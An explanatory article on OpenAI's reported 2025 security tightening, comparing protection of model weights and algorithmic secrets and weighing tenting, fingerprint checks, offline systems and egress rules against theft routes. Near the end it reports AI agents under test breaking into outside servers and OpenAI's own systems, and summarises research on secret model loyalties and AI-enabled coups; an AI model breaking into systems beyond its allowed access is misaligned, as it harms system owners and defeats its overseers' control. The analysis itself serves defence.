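# OpenAI's reported tightening of internal security in 2025

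## What OpenAI had to protect in 2025, and how it could be lost

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal security over the previous months to keep competitors and foreign governments from getting its technology. Most of that technology consists of computer files and what its researchers know, and measures that protect the files may not protect the knowledge.

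### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers, using huge amounts of text, until the model's output is useful. The final numbers are called the model weights. OpenAI's blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", and anyone who has those files can run the model.

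Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model is several terabytes. By her account, producing such a file takes a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a thief needs none of these and can modify the model at will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that stolen weights could come without any of the safeguards that developers can apply when they release weights on purpose.

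The size of the file helps the defender a little. OpenRouter's catalogue entry *DeepSeek R1* (2025) lists 671 billion weights for R1, a Chinese model that anyone may download. At one byte each, they would take up about 670 gigabytes. A larger file of four terabytes would take about nine hours to leave a building over a steady connection of one gigabit per second. Security engineers call network traffic that leaves a protected environment egress, and a company can hope to notice or block nine hours of unusual egress.

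The weights of a working model have to be online, where an attacker can try to reach them. Every question to ChatGPT goes to a machine that has the weights loaded, and researchers need them at hand to train the next version. OpenAI contrasted this with other valuable secrets, such as cryptocurrency keys, which their owner can keep on a device that never connects to the internet.

### Algorithmic secrets

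Knowing how to build or train a model is a separate asset. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished part of that knowledge, including the model's design, the order of its training steps, small practical tricks, and untried research ideas. Toner told the Senate that such a secret often fits in a few sentences, and sometimes in one.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of how to guard algorithmic secrets. It draws on consultations with 20 specialists, most of them from various branches of security. Participants gave the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, as an example of a great idea that can be stated briefly. Its inventors published it, but participants thought that if it had been kept secret, it could have leaked through an overheard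 phone call or a chat at a party. Other secrets are too long to memorise, such as a custom training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND team saw no strong link between how much a secret is worth and how easy it is to defend.

Better methods reduce the computing power a company needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computation required for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year behind would need, on average, about three times as much computing power to get the same result.

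Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have gained a lasting advantage in making models usable. The rival would still have needed chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang could run stolen weights on rented machines, but it could do little with a training method except sell it.

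The two assets therefore need different protection. A company can keep weights on a small number of servers, ban them from laptops, restrict who may open the files and monitor what leaves. It cannot do the same with methods, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. It can, however, reduce the number of people who know the whole of anything important, and the RAND team makes this kind of compartmentalisation its central principle. This hampers research, since scientists work by telling each other things. The specialists whom RAND consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures were burdensome, but disagreed about whether protecting the ideas justified the burden.

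OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) already listed "model weights, algorithmic secrets, and other sensitive assets" as the things to protect, and ranked unreleased weights highest.

### Four routes of loss

The cases in Toner's testimony fall under four routes. They differ in who does the taking and in what that person needs to reach.

1. **Copying a model through its public service.** Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies some of the other's abilities. Companies do this to their own models all the time, to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it as an ordinary customer, by sending a great many questions and keeping the answers as training material. In early 2026 Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges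 of this kind. That is under 700 exchanges per account. The copier gets no weights this way and, as Toner stresses, cannot take a whole model. Distillation speeds up or replaces some stages of training, and the copier has to supply the rest.

2. **Intrusion from outside.** In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The attacker was a private individual, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, and OpenAI told its employees but not the public. A suspected Chinese group had less luck in 2024. Its members posed as ChatGPT users and emailed OpenAI staff with malware attached, which would have let them take screenshots and extract data. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, quotes the company as saying that its filters stopped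 the messages before they arrived. Suppliers are exposed too: in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies.

3. **An insider taking files.** An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access. Linwei Ding, who worked at Google, removed large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. He had no need to break in, which is what separates his case from the intrusion of 2023.

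4. **Knowledge leaving with staff who change employer.** Suppose that a researcher spends a year testing ten ways to train a model, and nine of them fail. On her first day at a competitor she can spare her new colleagues the nine failures, and she need not have copied a single file. Toner told the Senate that algorithmic secrets frequently travel between companies, and between countries, in this way.

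The last two routes can occur together. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes recent lawsuits in which an AI company accused a departing employee of taking material in the final days of the job and going straight to a competitor. A firm can sue over the files and perhaps get them back, but it is much harder to recover what the employee remembers.

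The public evidence includes large-scale distillation, one intrusion at OpenAI that reached algorithmic secrets, and the criminal conviction of an insider at Google. The evidence for theft of weights is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public, and a company that lost its weights would have stronger reasons for silence. The specialists in the RAND study rated human threats, such as recruited informants and careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

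### DeepSeek and the release of R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. The hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, only months earlier. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 matched o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It also published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially.

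R1 was also about 27 times cheaper to use than o1. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's prices for o1, $15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $60 per million of output, with DeepSeek's $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors had bet that leading AI would need ever more American chips and data centres, and a cheap Chinese model put that in doubt.

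Some of the alarm came from misreading DeepSeek's report that the final training run of V3, the model family from which it developed R1, used $5.6 million of computing. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Even so, they judge that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing and budget.

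OpenAI had a more particular reason to take notice. It had developed o1 under the codename Strawberry, and staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. Now a competitor had a comparable model and was publicly explaining how to make one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method for an early version called R1-Zero. The model attempts each question 16 times, a simple rule checks which final answers are correct, and training then favours the attempts that scored above their group's average. During this training, the model's accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The core of the method can be stated in two or three sentences, but using it requires a strong starting model and a great deal of computing.

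R1's existence does not show theft. The RAND team gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and work out themselves, and OpenAI had put o1 on sale. OpenAI nonetheless alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would be a loss by route 1. DeepSeek did not comment at the time.

### The report of July 2025

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had split sensitive projects into closed groups, put fingerprint checks on some rooms, moved some technology onto offline systems and blocked unapproved outgoing network connections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised the same measures. The work had begun in 2024 and sped up after the release of R1, according to the article text in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

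Is that account accurate, given that its sources are anonymous? Were the measures new, when OpenAI had written about protecting the same assets a year earlier? Did OpenAI adopt them because of DeepSeek, even though a company can distil a model without entering an office or an internal network? Would they work, and if so, against which of the four routes and for which of the two assets?

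## The July 2025 press report and its sources

The Financial Times article, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, seems to have been out by 7 July 2025 in the United States. The technology site TechCrunch retold it that day, judging by the web address that a Danish forum user posted with an excerpt in *OpenAI tightens the screws on security to keep away prying eyes* (nyheder, 2025). Benzinga's *After DeepSeek Scandal, OpenAI Locks Down Its Labs* (2025) followed at 4:54 a.m. on 8 July, and later that day SiliconANGLE treated the story as that day's news. Both dates would be correct if the article was published on the evening of 7 July in California, when it was already 8 July in London. The outlets that repeated the story credited the newspaper but did not name its reporter.

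### What the newspaper reported

The news digest OODA Loop reprinted the opening of the article. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) gives the fullest version of the rest. The measures covered who could know about a project, physical and network access, and hiring.

"Information tenting" was OpenAI's internal name for limiting a project's details to a named group of staff. In 2024, for example, staff had to be certain that their colleagues were in the same tent before discussing Strawberry (later called o1) in open office space.

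One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", meaning that an employee knew either all of a project's details or none. In SiliconANGLE's version, the same person added that OpenAI was now formally briefing more people on the parts of restricted projects they needed to know about, while keeping other parts from them. For example, an engineer who sets up servers for a new model might learn how much memory it needs without learning how the researchers trained it. The often-repeated quote therefore describes an earlier stage of tenting, which OpenAI had already relaxed somewhat by July 2025.

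OpenAI required a fingerprint scan to enter certain rooms in its San Francisco office. It had also increased security at its data centres, which house the computers that run its models. It is unclear how. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* mentions stricter entry rules, while Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, presumes this involved guards.

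OpenAI kept much of its proprietary technology offline, in environments isolated from its wider networks. To keep model weights from leaking, it also had what Cryptopolitan quotes as a "deny-by-default egress policy", which stopped systems from connecting to the internet without specific approval.

OpenAI was also adding security staff, "aggressively", according to one person close to its security team. The coverage named two senior appointments from 2024. Dane Stuckey joined from the data-analysis company Palantir in October as chief information security officer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, joined the board. Matt Knight, the vice president of security products, was leading work on using OpenAI's language models to defend against cyber attacks.

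The remaining items came with almost no detail. OpenAI had made its vetting of staff stricter, and it had added unspecified measures against distillation.

### The unnamed sources and OpenAI's reply

The newspaper attributed its account to several people close to OpenAI, one of whom was close to the security team. "Close to" can describe a current employee, a former one, an adviser or an investor, and these people would know different things. Later accounts differ on who made the "everything or nothing" remark. Cryptopolitan attributes it to an employee, and SiliconANGLE to "one person". McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* attributes it to a person familiar with the policies.

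An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" because it wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI also said that no specific incident had prompted the changes. Cryptopolitan wrote that the company had denied reacting to its competition, but neither City AM nor The Decoder reports such a broad denial.

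The reply seems to conflict with the statement by the person close to the security team that the DeepSeek episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". But they could both be true, because a model released in January 2025 could still have sped up a security programme that began in 2024, even though the programme was not a response to it.

OpenAI did not dispute any of the controls in its reported reply. This is weak evidence that the description of them is accurate, because OpenAI does object to Financial Times stories it considers wrong.

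TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team, which studied whether its models could cause catastrophes. A spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had not disbanded the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The dispute was over whether this amounted to closing the team.

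However, a company has good reason to deny that it closed a safety team, and much less reason to correct a newspaper that overstates how strict its security is, since the exaggeration might deter thieves or reassure investors.

Several people with some access described the controls in specific detail, and the list went uncontested, so each kind of control probably existed somewhere in OpenAI by mid-2025. There is much less evidence of how widely each one applied. An employee who uses a fingerprint reader knows about that door, but not necessarily about others. If the tenting works, someone inside one tent should not know how many other tents there are or who belongs to them. To find out what share of OpenAI's systems were offline, or how many exceptions the egress rule allowed, a reporter would need an internal document or a person who ran those systems. The source close to the security team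 may have been such a person, but none of the retellings attributes the fingerprint readers, the offline systems or the egress rule to a particular source. The retellings also don't include the number of rooms, the size of a tent or the number of security staff hired.

### One article in a dozen versions

The story comes from one Financial Times article, so the roughly dozen other outlets that ran it do not independently corroborate it. TechCrunch's text, which the blog bdtechtube (2025) reposted in full, credits the Financial Times for its account of the measures. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* credits TechCrunch. Both outlets asked OpenAI for comment, but TechRadar got no answer and TechCrunch's text contains none. The fuller versions of the story quote nobody at OpenAI whom the Financial Times had not already quoted.

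Agreement among these versions therefore adds nothing to the evidence, but their differences show which details were lost in retelling.

The area covered by the fingerprint checks grows from one version to the next. Cryptopolitan puts them on certain rooms in San Francisco, and TechCrunch on "office areas". McKay writes "certain office areas" in the body of his article but "office access" in the summary at the top. TechRadar says only that the offices use fingerprint scans for access. Wilkins puts the scanners "around" the offices and adds security airlocks like those of an industrial cleanroom. None of the other fuller versions mentions airlocks, which may come from a misreading of "air-gapped", a term for a computer with no connection to outside networks.

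The narrow version, which limits the scans to "certain rooms", is the most credible, because a writer in a hurry could easily drop those words but has little reason to invent them. SiliconANGLE also supports it by mentioning scans for "sensitive lab access", as does AiNews by mentioning secure areas.

The claim about isolated systems grew in much the same way. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI had air-gapped "portions" of its infrastructure, Cryptopolitan that it kept "much" of its technology offline, and McKay that it did so with its most sensitive technology. These claims differ, because a company could move its most sensitive files offline and leave nearly everything else connected. Wilkins wrote that the company's computers in general were cut off from the wider internet, which cannot be literally true because OpenAI's main product is a website. City AM combined the isolation with the tenting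 and reported that OpenAI now develops sensitive projects, such as o1, in offline environments. In the other versions, the o1 example is about who could talk to whom.

Several writers also merged the offline systems with the egress rule. According to The Decoder, internal systems stay offline until someone approves a connection. Particle.news' *OpenAI Completes Comprehensive Security Overhaul to Shield AI Models* says proprietary systems run on computers with a deny-by-default internet policy, and doesn't mention the isolation. A computer with no connection has no outgoing traffic to block, so the egress rule only makes sense for connected machines. A reader of the merged version could conclude that OpenAI keeps its weights offline, which is impossible for the weights behind ChatGPT. AiNews changed the rule differently, saying that employees must ask for approval before they connect to anything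 outside. That sounds like a limit on web browsing, whereas Cryptopolitan describes a limit on systems.

Other outlets' coverage also distorted the timeline. SiliconANGLE listed the fingerprint scans and the egress rule among "other new measures", and Particle.news announced that the whole framework "went live in early July", which is when the article came out. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports that approved staff now discuss o1 only in designated areas, although o1 had been on sale for months and the secrecy had applied before its release. The Financial Times had dated the start of the work to 2024, and McKay puts it in the summer of that year. The o1 example and both senior appointments predate DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI had publicly described some of its controls in 2024. The article is better evidence that these measures existed in July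 2025 than that they began then.

### Staff vetting and the worry about discrimination

Of the reported measures, vetting has been in the press the longest. On 19 June 2024, seven months before R1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were screening staff and applicants more closely. Its sources were people who worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The venture capital firm Sequoia was encouraging some of the companies it had invested in to do the same. The "enhanced vetting" reported in 2025 could be a further step or the same one reported again. Coverage of the two articles does not describe what OpenAI checks or for which jobs.

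Saxena, who retold the 2024 report for Asia Financial, gives an example of how such screening can work. Strider Technologies collects data on the methods that foreign agencies use against businesses, such as the Chinese "talent plan", which recruits scientists and engineers from abroad, often with very high pay. Its software uses the data to flag people for further screening. Saxena does not list OpenAI among Strider's customers.

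The argument for vetting is that an insider, like Linwei Ding at Google, already has access. H.R. McMaster, a former White House national security adviser, called the threat from Chinese intelligence agencies "absolutely real", and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called Chinese spying on American technology companies "a huge problem". Both have a professional interest in the subject, since McMaster advises companies on foreign espionage and Karp's company sells data analytics. Ding's conviction is evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, although one case at Google cannot show how common such thefts are.

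A security analyst quoted in the 2024 report said that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could leave a person open to exploitation, even someone who wished the company no harm. A foreign government might, for instance, threaten an engineer's parents. On this view, the company cannot find such risks by looking only at what employees have done.

That argument is also the best reason to worry about discrimination. In Silicon Valley, the people with family, degrees or former employers in China are mostly of Chinese descent. A check that counts such ties against a person will mainly affect them, whatever its designers intended. PYMNTS relayed the newspaper's concern about xenophobia in 2024, and the concern came up again with the 2025 article. Cryptopolitan wrote that insiders and observers feared scrutiny based on nationality instead of signs of a threat. City AM noted that much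 of the industry's technical talent is of Asian descent.

The problem is worse when the threat is rare. Suppose 1,000 employees across the industry have close ties to China and one of them is passing on secrets. A screen that catches this person and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will put about 50 innocent people under suspicion. If their employers then quietly keep everyone flagged away from their best projects, they will stop the leak but also damage the careers of those innocent people.

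The coverage contains no evidence that anything like this happened at OpenAI. The more detailed retellings include no example of an employee who lost access, an applicant the company rejected or a formal complaint, and no figures on whom OpenAI screened. It could still have happened, since rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and an employee outside a tent may not know that the tent exists. For now, the worry is based on how this kind of screening works, not on anything known about OpenAI's decisions.

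Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, have since pressed companies to count employees by nationality. In April 2026 they sent identical letters to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes from the copy addressed to Amazon. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals the company employed, how many of them had direct or indirect privileged access to model weights, and how that number had changed over time. Nationality is a cruder measure than the analyst's "ties", because it leaves out an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai but includes a Chinese citizen who left as a child and has no one there. The senators also asked how each company vets and monitors people in roles with privileged access, a question that applies regardless of nationality.

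## How each reported control works and what it can stop

Tenting limits access to people on a list, a fingerprint scanner checks a person's identity before letting them in, and an egress rule allows connections only to destinations approved in advance. With an offline system, someone decides beforehand to run it without an outside connection. None of the four reported controls checks what people intend to do once they have access. The Financial Times described the controls only briefly, but all four are standard tools, and OpenAI's versions probably resemble the usual ones.

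### Information tenting

In practice, a tent is a list of people allowed to know about a project. Typically the project's leader or a security officer decides that a colleague needs to know about it. The colleague gets a briefing on what the project is, which parts of it are secret and whom she may discuss it with. Security staff call this reading someone in. Her name goes on the list, and her account gets access to the project's documents, chat channels and code. When she moves to other work, someone should take her name off the list, though she will still remember what she learned.

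Computers can enforce most of this by blocking a document for anyone not on its access list, but they cannot stop two people from talking over lunch. That is why staff had to confirm a colleague's status before discussing Strawberry. Most people talk freely at work unless they remember a reason not to, and the rule required them to check first. Someone who wants to pass on a secret will ignore it, so it mainly prevents accidental disclosures. These are a large part of the problem, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that technical controls alone cannot deal with them.

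The main benefit of a tent is that fewer people can leak. In a hypothetical case, each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance, p, of leaking it while it still matters. If people act independently, the chance that all n of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That is about 86% for 2,000 people and about 5% for 50.

The formula also allows a rough comparison with staff vetting. If better screening halved each person's probability of leaking, to 0.0005, the chance of a leak among 2,000 people would fall only to about 63%. Cutting the list to 50 people reduces the chance far more, and it doesn't require anyone to judge which employees are trustworthy.

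The numbers are invented, and one in a thousand may be much too high or too low. The model is also crude, because people differ in how risky they are and their risks are not really independent. A foreign agency that recruits one employee may ask him about his friends. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed a secret is: how many people need it to do their jobs, how large it is, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product.

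A tent can also be too coarse. When staff knew either everything about a project or nothing, its leader had to decide whether to let in each outsider who could help with one part. If an engineer only had to set up the servers, the leader could either let her learn the training method too or plan the servers without her. After a few hundred such decisions, either so many people are in the tent that it protects very little, or the work has slowed down badly. SiliconANGLE reported this kind of friction at OpenAI, where teams allegedly found it harder to work together and development slowed.

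Finer compartments limit how much most leaks can give away. If a hypothetical project has 210 people in a single tent, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking everything they know, there is about a 19% chance that the whole project leaks. If the project is instead split into five parts, ten leaders might know all five while the other 200 people each know one, with 40 to a part. The chance of some leak is still about 19%, because 210 people still have something to leak. But only a leader can leak the whole project at once, and the chance of that is about 1%. Fifty people know each part, so each part has about a 5% chance of leaking.

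Dividing information among groups helps less when the valuable part is small. A method that takes two or three sentences to state, like the core of R1's training, is too short to divide usefully among five groups, so the company can only choose which group gets it.

Finer compartments also take more administration, because someone has to decide who may read each document. RAND's framework has five security levels, matched to attackers of increasing ability. The first two are largely ordinary good practice. The third, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, adds formal classification and compartments, and the RAND team expects the constraints on daily work to become noticeable at this level.

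Membership lists have to apply to software as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might show a user material from a project she has not joined, even if she did not try to get it. The remedy is to give the assistant only the access of whoever is using it at the time, but this requires an accurate list for every file the assistant can search. A company that builds such assistants, and whose staff use them all day, has more reason than most to limit their access correctly.

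Tenting reduces the number of people who know about a project, but it does not restrain the people inside the tent. A researcher who leaves for a competitor still takes what she learned with her.

### Fingerprint checks

An ordinary office door lock checks whether a badge is valid but not who is holding it, so anyone with a lost, stolen or borrowed badge can open the door.

A fingerprint scanner makes entry depend on something an employee cannot easily lend. When she enrols, the scanner records the ridges on her finger and turns them into a numerical summary. At the door it makes a new summary and compares the two. Two readings of the same finger never agree exactly, so the system accepts any match that is close enough. A standard set too low will let in some strangers, while one set too high will lock out employees with a cut or a damp finger.

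After the system identifies the person at the door, it checks a list of who may enter that room. As with tenting, whoever keeps the list decides who gets in. The scanner makes it harder to impersonate someone on the list. It also gives investigators a more reliable record, because an employee cannot so easily claim that someone else used her badge.

The scanner is particularly useful with tenting. If everyone in a room belongs to the same tent, they can leave a diagram on the whiteboard and talk without first checking who is listening. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes shoulder surfing (reading a screen from nearby), which the RAND team added to an earlier list that covered only model weights. Someone may be able to pick up a short idea by glancing at a monitor, but they couldn't copy terabytes of weights that way.

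The scanner admits anyone on the list, whatever their intentions, and does not check what people carry out. It would admit an insider with legitimate access, such as Linwei Ding had at Google. It also does not stop intruders who come in over a network. Of the 44 kinds of attack in RAND's catalogue, nine involve unauthorised physical access. A locked room helps against only some of those nine, because others take place in homes, shared workspaces, hotels and conference venues, where the company does not control entry.

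A scanner in an office is also far from the weights, which are on servers in data centres. It can protect screens, papers, laptops and conversations, so it probably does more for algorithmic secrets than for the weights. The reported tightening of security at OpenAI's data centres would matter more for the weights.

### Offline systems

A remote attacker needs a chain of connections to reach a computer, and an offline system breaks that chain. A thief in another country may steal an employee's password and still have nowhere to enter it. If a malicious program does get onto the machine, it has no ordinary connection for sending anything back.

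How well an isolated computer protects data depends on what people store on it and how carefully they check transfers in and out. The company has to provide an approved way to transfer files, because researchers need new software and want to take their results away. Isolation also shifts the risk from network access to physical access, since anyone who wants the data must reach the machine or someone who can use it. This is one reason to put a fingerprint scanner on the door.

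Isolation has limits even when everyone follows the rules. The attacks that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include digital access to isolated networks and the use of stray signals from electronic equipment. For the two highest security levels, they therefore describe isolated facilities shielded against such signals. They expect that measures at those levels would change how a company operates, and that some might require government help.

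The larger difficulty for OpenAI is that the weights of a model in use have to be online. Keeping one copy offline doesn't protect the copies serving customers, and a thief needs only one. The RAND catalogue includes attacks on additional, less secure copies of sensitive data.

Offline storage is therefore most valuable for things that exist in few copies and that few people need every day. These could include the finished weights of an unreleased model, design documents or records of old experiments. Training could also run offline in principle, since the thousands of chips involved don't need the internet to exchange data with each other. But researchers monitor and adjust training while it runs, so they would have to work inside the isolated network or accept some connection to it.

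RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) judged that protecting online models against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible", according to SecurityWeek. RAND defines such an attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The report said that the necessary defences could take five years to put in place. They included completely isolated networks and hardware that would decrypt the weights only inside itself, so that a model could answer questions without its readable weights ever leaving the chip. Such hardware would give a public model some of the protection of an offline one.

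### Deny-by-default egress

The egress rule applies to connected machines. Suppose a machine in OpenAI's research environment needs a software update and tries to reach the company's own software store. The request passes through a gateway, a checkpoint on the route out, which checks the destination against an allowlist of destinations approved in advance. The store is on the list, so the gateway forwards the request and logs it.

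A minute later, a program on the same machine tries to send a file to a storage site the company hasn't approved. The gateway finds no entry for the site and drops the connection. The refused attempt is now in the log, and someone in security may want to know what the program was doing.

The gateway could block the program's connection without identifying the program as malicious. The program may have been a harmless tool that a researcher installed without realising that it sends usage data to its maker. Deny-by-default also blocks an attacker's new site from the start, whereas a gateway that blocked only known bad destinations would let the connection through. The drawback is that deny-by-default also blocks many sites that researchers would like to use.

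Each approval weakens the rule slightly, so its strength depends on the people who approve entries. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used private links where it could to keep the list short, but that exceptions were sometimes vital for research. Configuration mistakes can also weaken the rule, and the specialists RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit a badly configured system.

An allowlist checks where data is going but does little to check what the data contains. An approved connection could still carry data that should have stayed inside, and a company needs other monitoring to notice this. The company also has to defend the systems behind the gateway, because AI agents as well as people may look for a way through. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside servers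 and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Controls on outgoing traffic can help protect model weights because the files are so large. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a steady connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If approved destinations normally receive far less data than that, the transfer should stand out even if it goes to one of them.

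In May 2025, Anthropic also used the size of its weights to help protect them. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data may leave the secure environments that hold the weights, and says that unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. If the limit in the example were ten megabits per second, the same file would take about 18.5 days to transfer. At one megabit per second it would take about six months, which gives the defenders plenty of time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights undetected, even after taking over much of the rest of its systems. The project had a side benefit, because Anthropic first had to work out where its data was going. The coverage of OpenAI's egress rule mentions approval of destinations but no speed limit.

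Algorithmic secrets are too small to be protected in this way. A 100-word paragraph explaining a training method takes up about 600 bytes, or 4,800 bits. Even at one megabit per second, sending it would take about five thousandths of a second, and an employee who understands the method does not need the network to take it out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought that people were trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

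The two assets overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a rule that keeps the weights inside the company also protects part of the method. They treat protecting the weights as the foundation and add further measures to protect ideas. A company may still protect one asset more heavily, for instance if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

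### The controls against the routes of loss

The four controls cover the four routes very unevenly.

| Control | Copying through the public service | Intrusion from outside | An insider taking files | Knowledge leaving with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | No effect | Limits what an intruder can open with one stolen account | Limits which files each person can reach | Reduces how many people know a secret, and how much each of them knows |
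| Fingerprint checks | No effect | Keep strangers out of certain rooms, but do nothing against attacks over a network | Keep out staff who are not on the room's list, but admit those who are | Small effect: fewer people see or overhear things |
| Offline systems | No effect: customers use models that are online | Strong for the data on them, and none for copies elsewhere | Force the insider to go to the machine or use an approved transfer | No effect on what people remember |
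| Deny-by-default egress | No effect: answers to customers leave by an approved path | Blocks transfers to unapproved destinations | Blocks the same transfers, but not files that someone carries out by hand | No effect |

None of the four controls stops distillation, because it uses the answers ChatGPT gives to customers. OpenAI would need other measures, such as limiting accounts or monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions.

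The controls work best together, against someone who wants the weights of an unreleased model. An employee outside the project would have to get onto its list, or use the account of someone on it, and then get a very large file past the gateway or out of a locked room. She could fail at any of these steps, and each would probably leave a record. None of these obstacles would stop a researcher from leaving with an idea in her head. Only tenting does much to prevent that, and only by keeping her from learning the idea in the first place.

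### Whom the controls constrain

All of these controls depend on people who grant access. An engineer who wants to open a file, enter a room or reach a new website has to persuade them. The people who grant access, and the executives above them, can get it more easily. A chief executive can probably get into a tent by asking. Multi-party approval, which OpenAI said in 2024 that it used for access to weights, makes it harder for anyone to act alone because more than one person has to agree. It is weaker if all the approvers work for the person who wants access.

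Security planners in general find powerful insiders difficult to defend against. RAND puts a disloyal senior researcher in the same class of threat as a team of ten professional hackers with $1 million to spend, because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. Anthropic's policy for the security level it adopted in May 2025 covers basic risks from employees but treats "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP*. Anthropic listed better defences against more sophisticated insiders among the work still to do.

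*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the leaders of an AI company could themselves be the threat. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might seize power without them. The paper warns about leaders who have exclusive use of the most capable systems, and about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everybody's.

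Tenting affects both dangers because it reduces the number of employees who could notice them. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of noticing misuse and reporting it. By the same formula used for leaks, a report is almost certain if 2,000 people know, but the chance falls to about 39% if only 50 do. In this example, the cut that lowered the risk of a leak from 86% to 5% also makes it more likely than not that misuse goes unreported. The real chance of a report could be even lower, since a leader who intends misuse can choose the members of the tent, and members may keep quiet for fear of losing their place in it.

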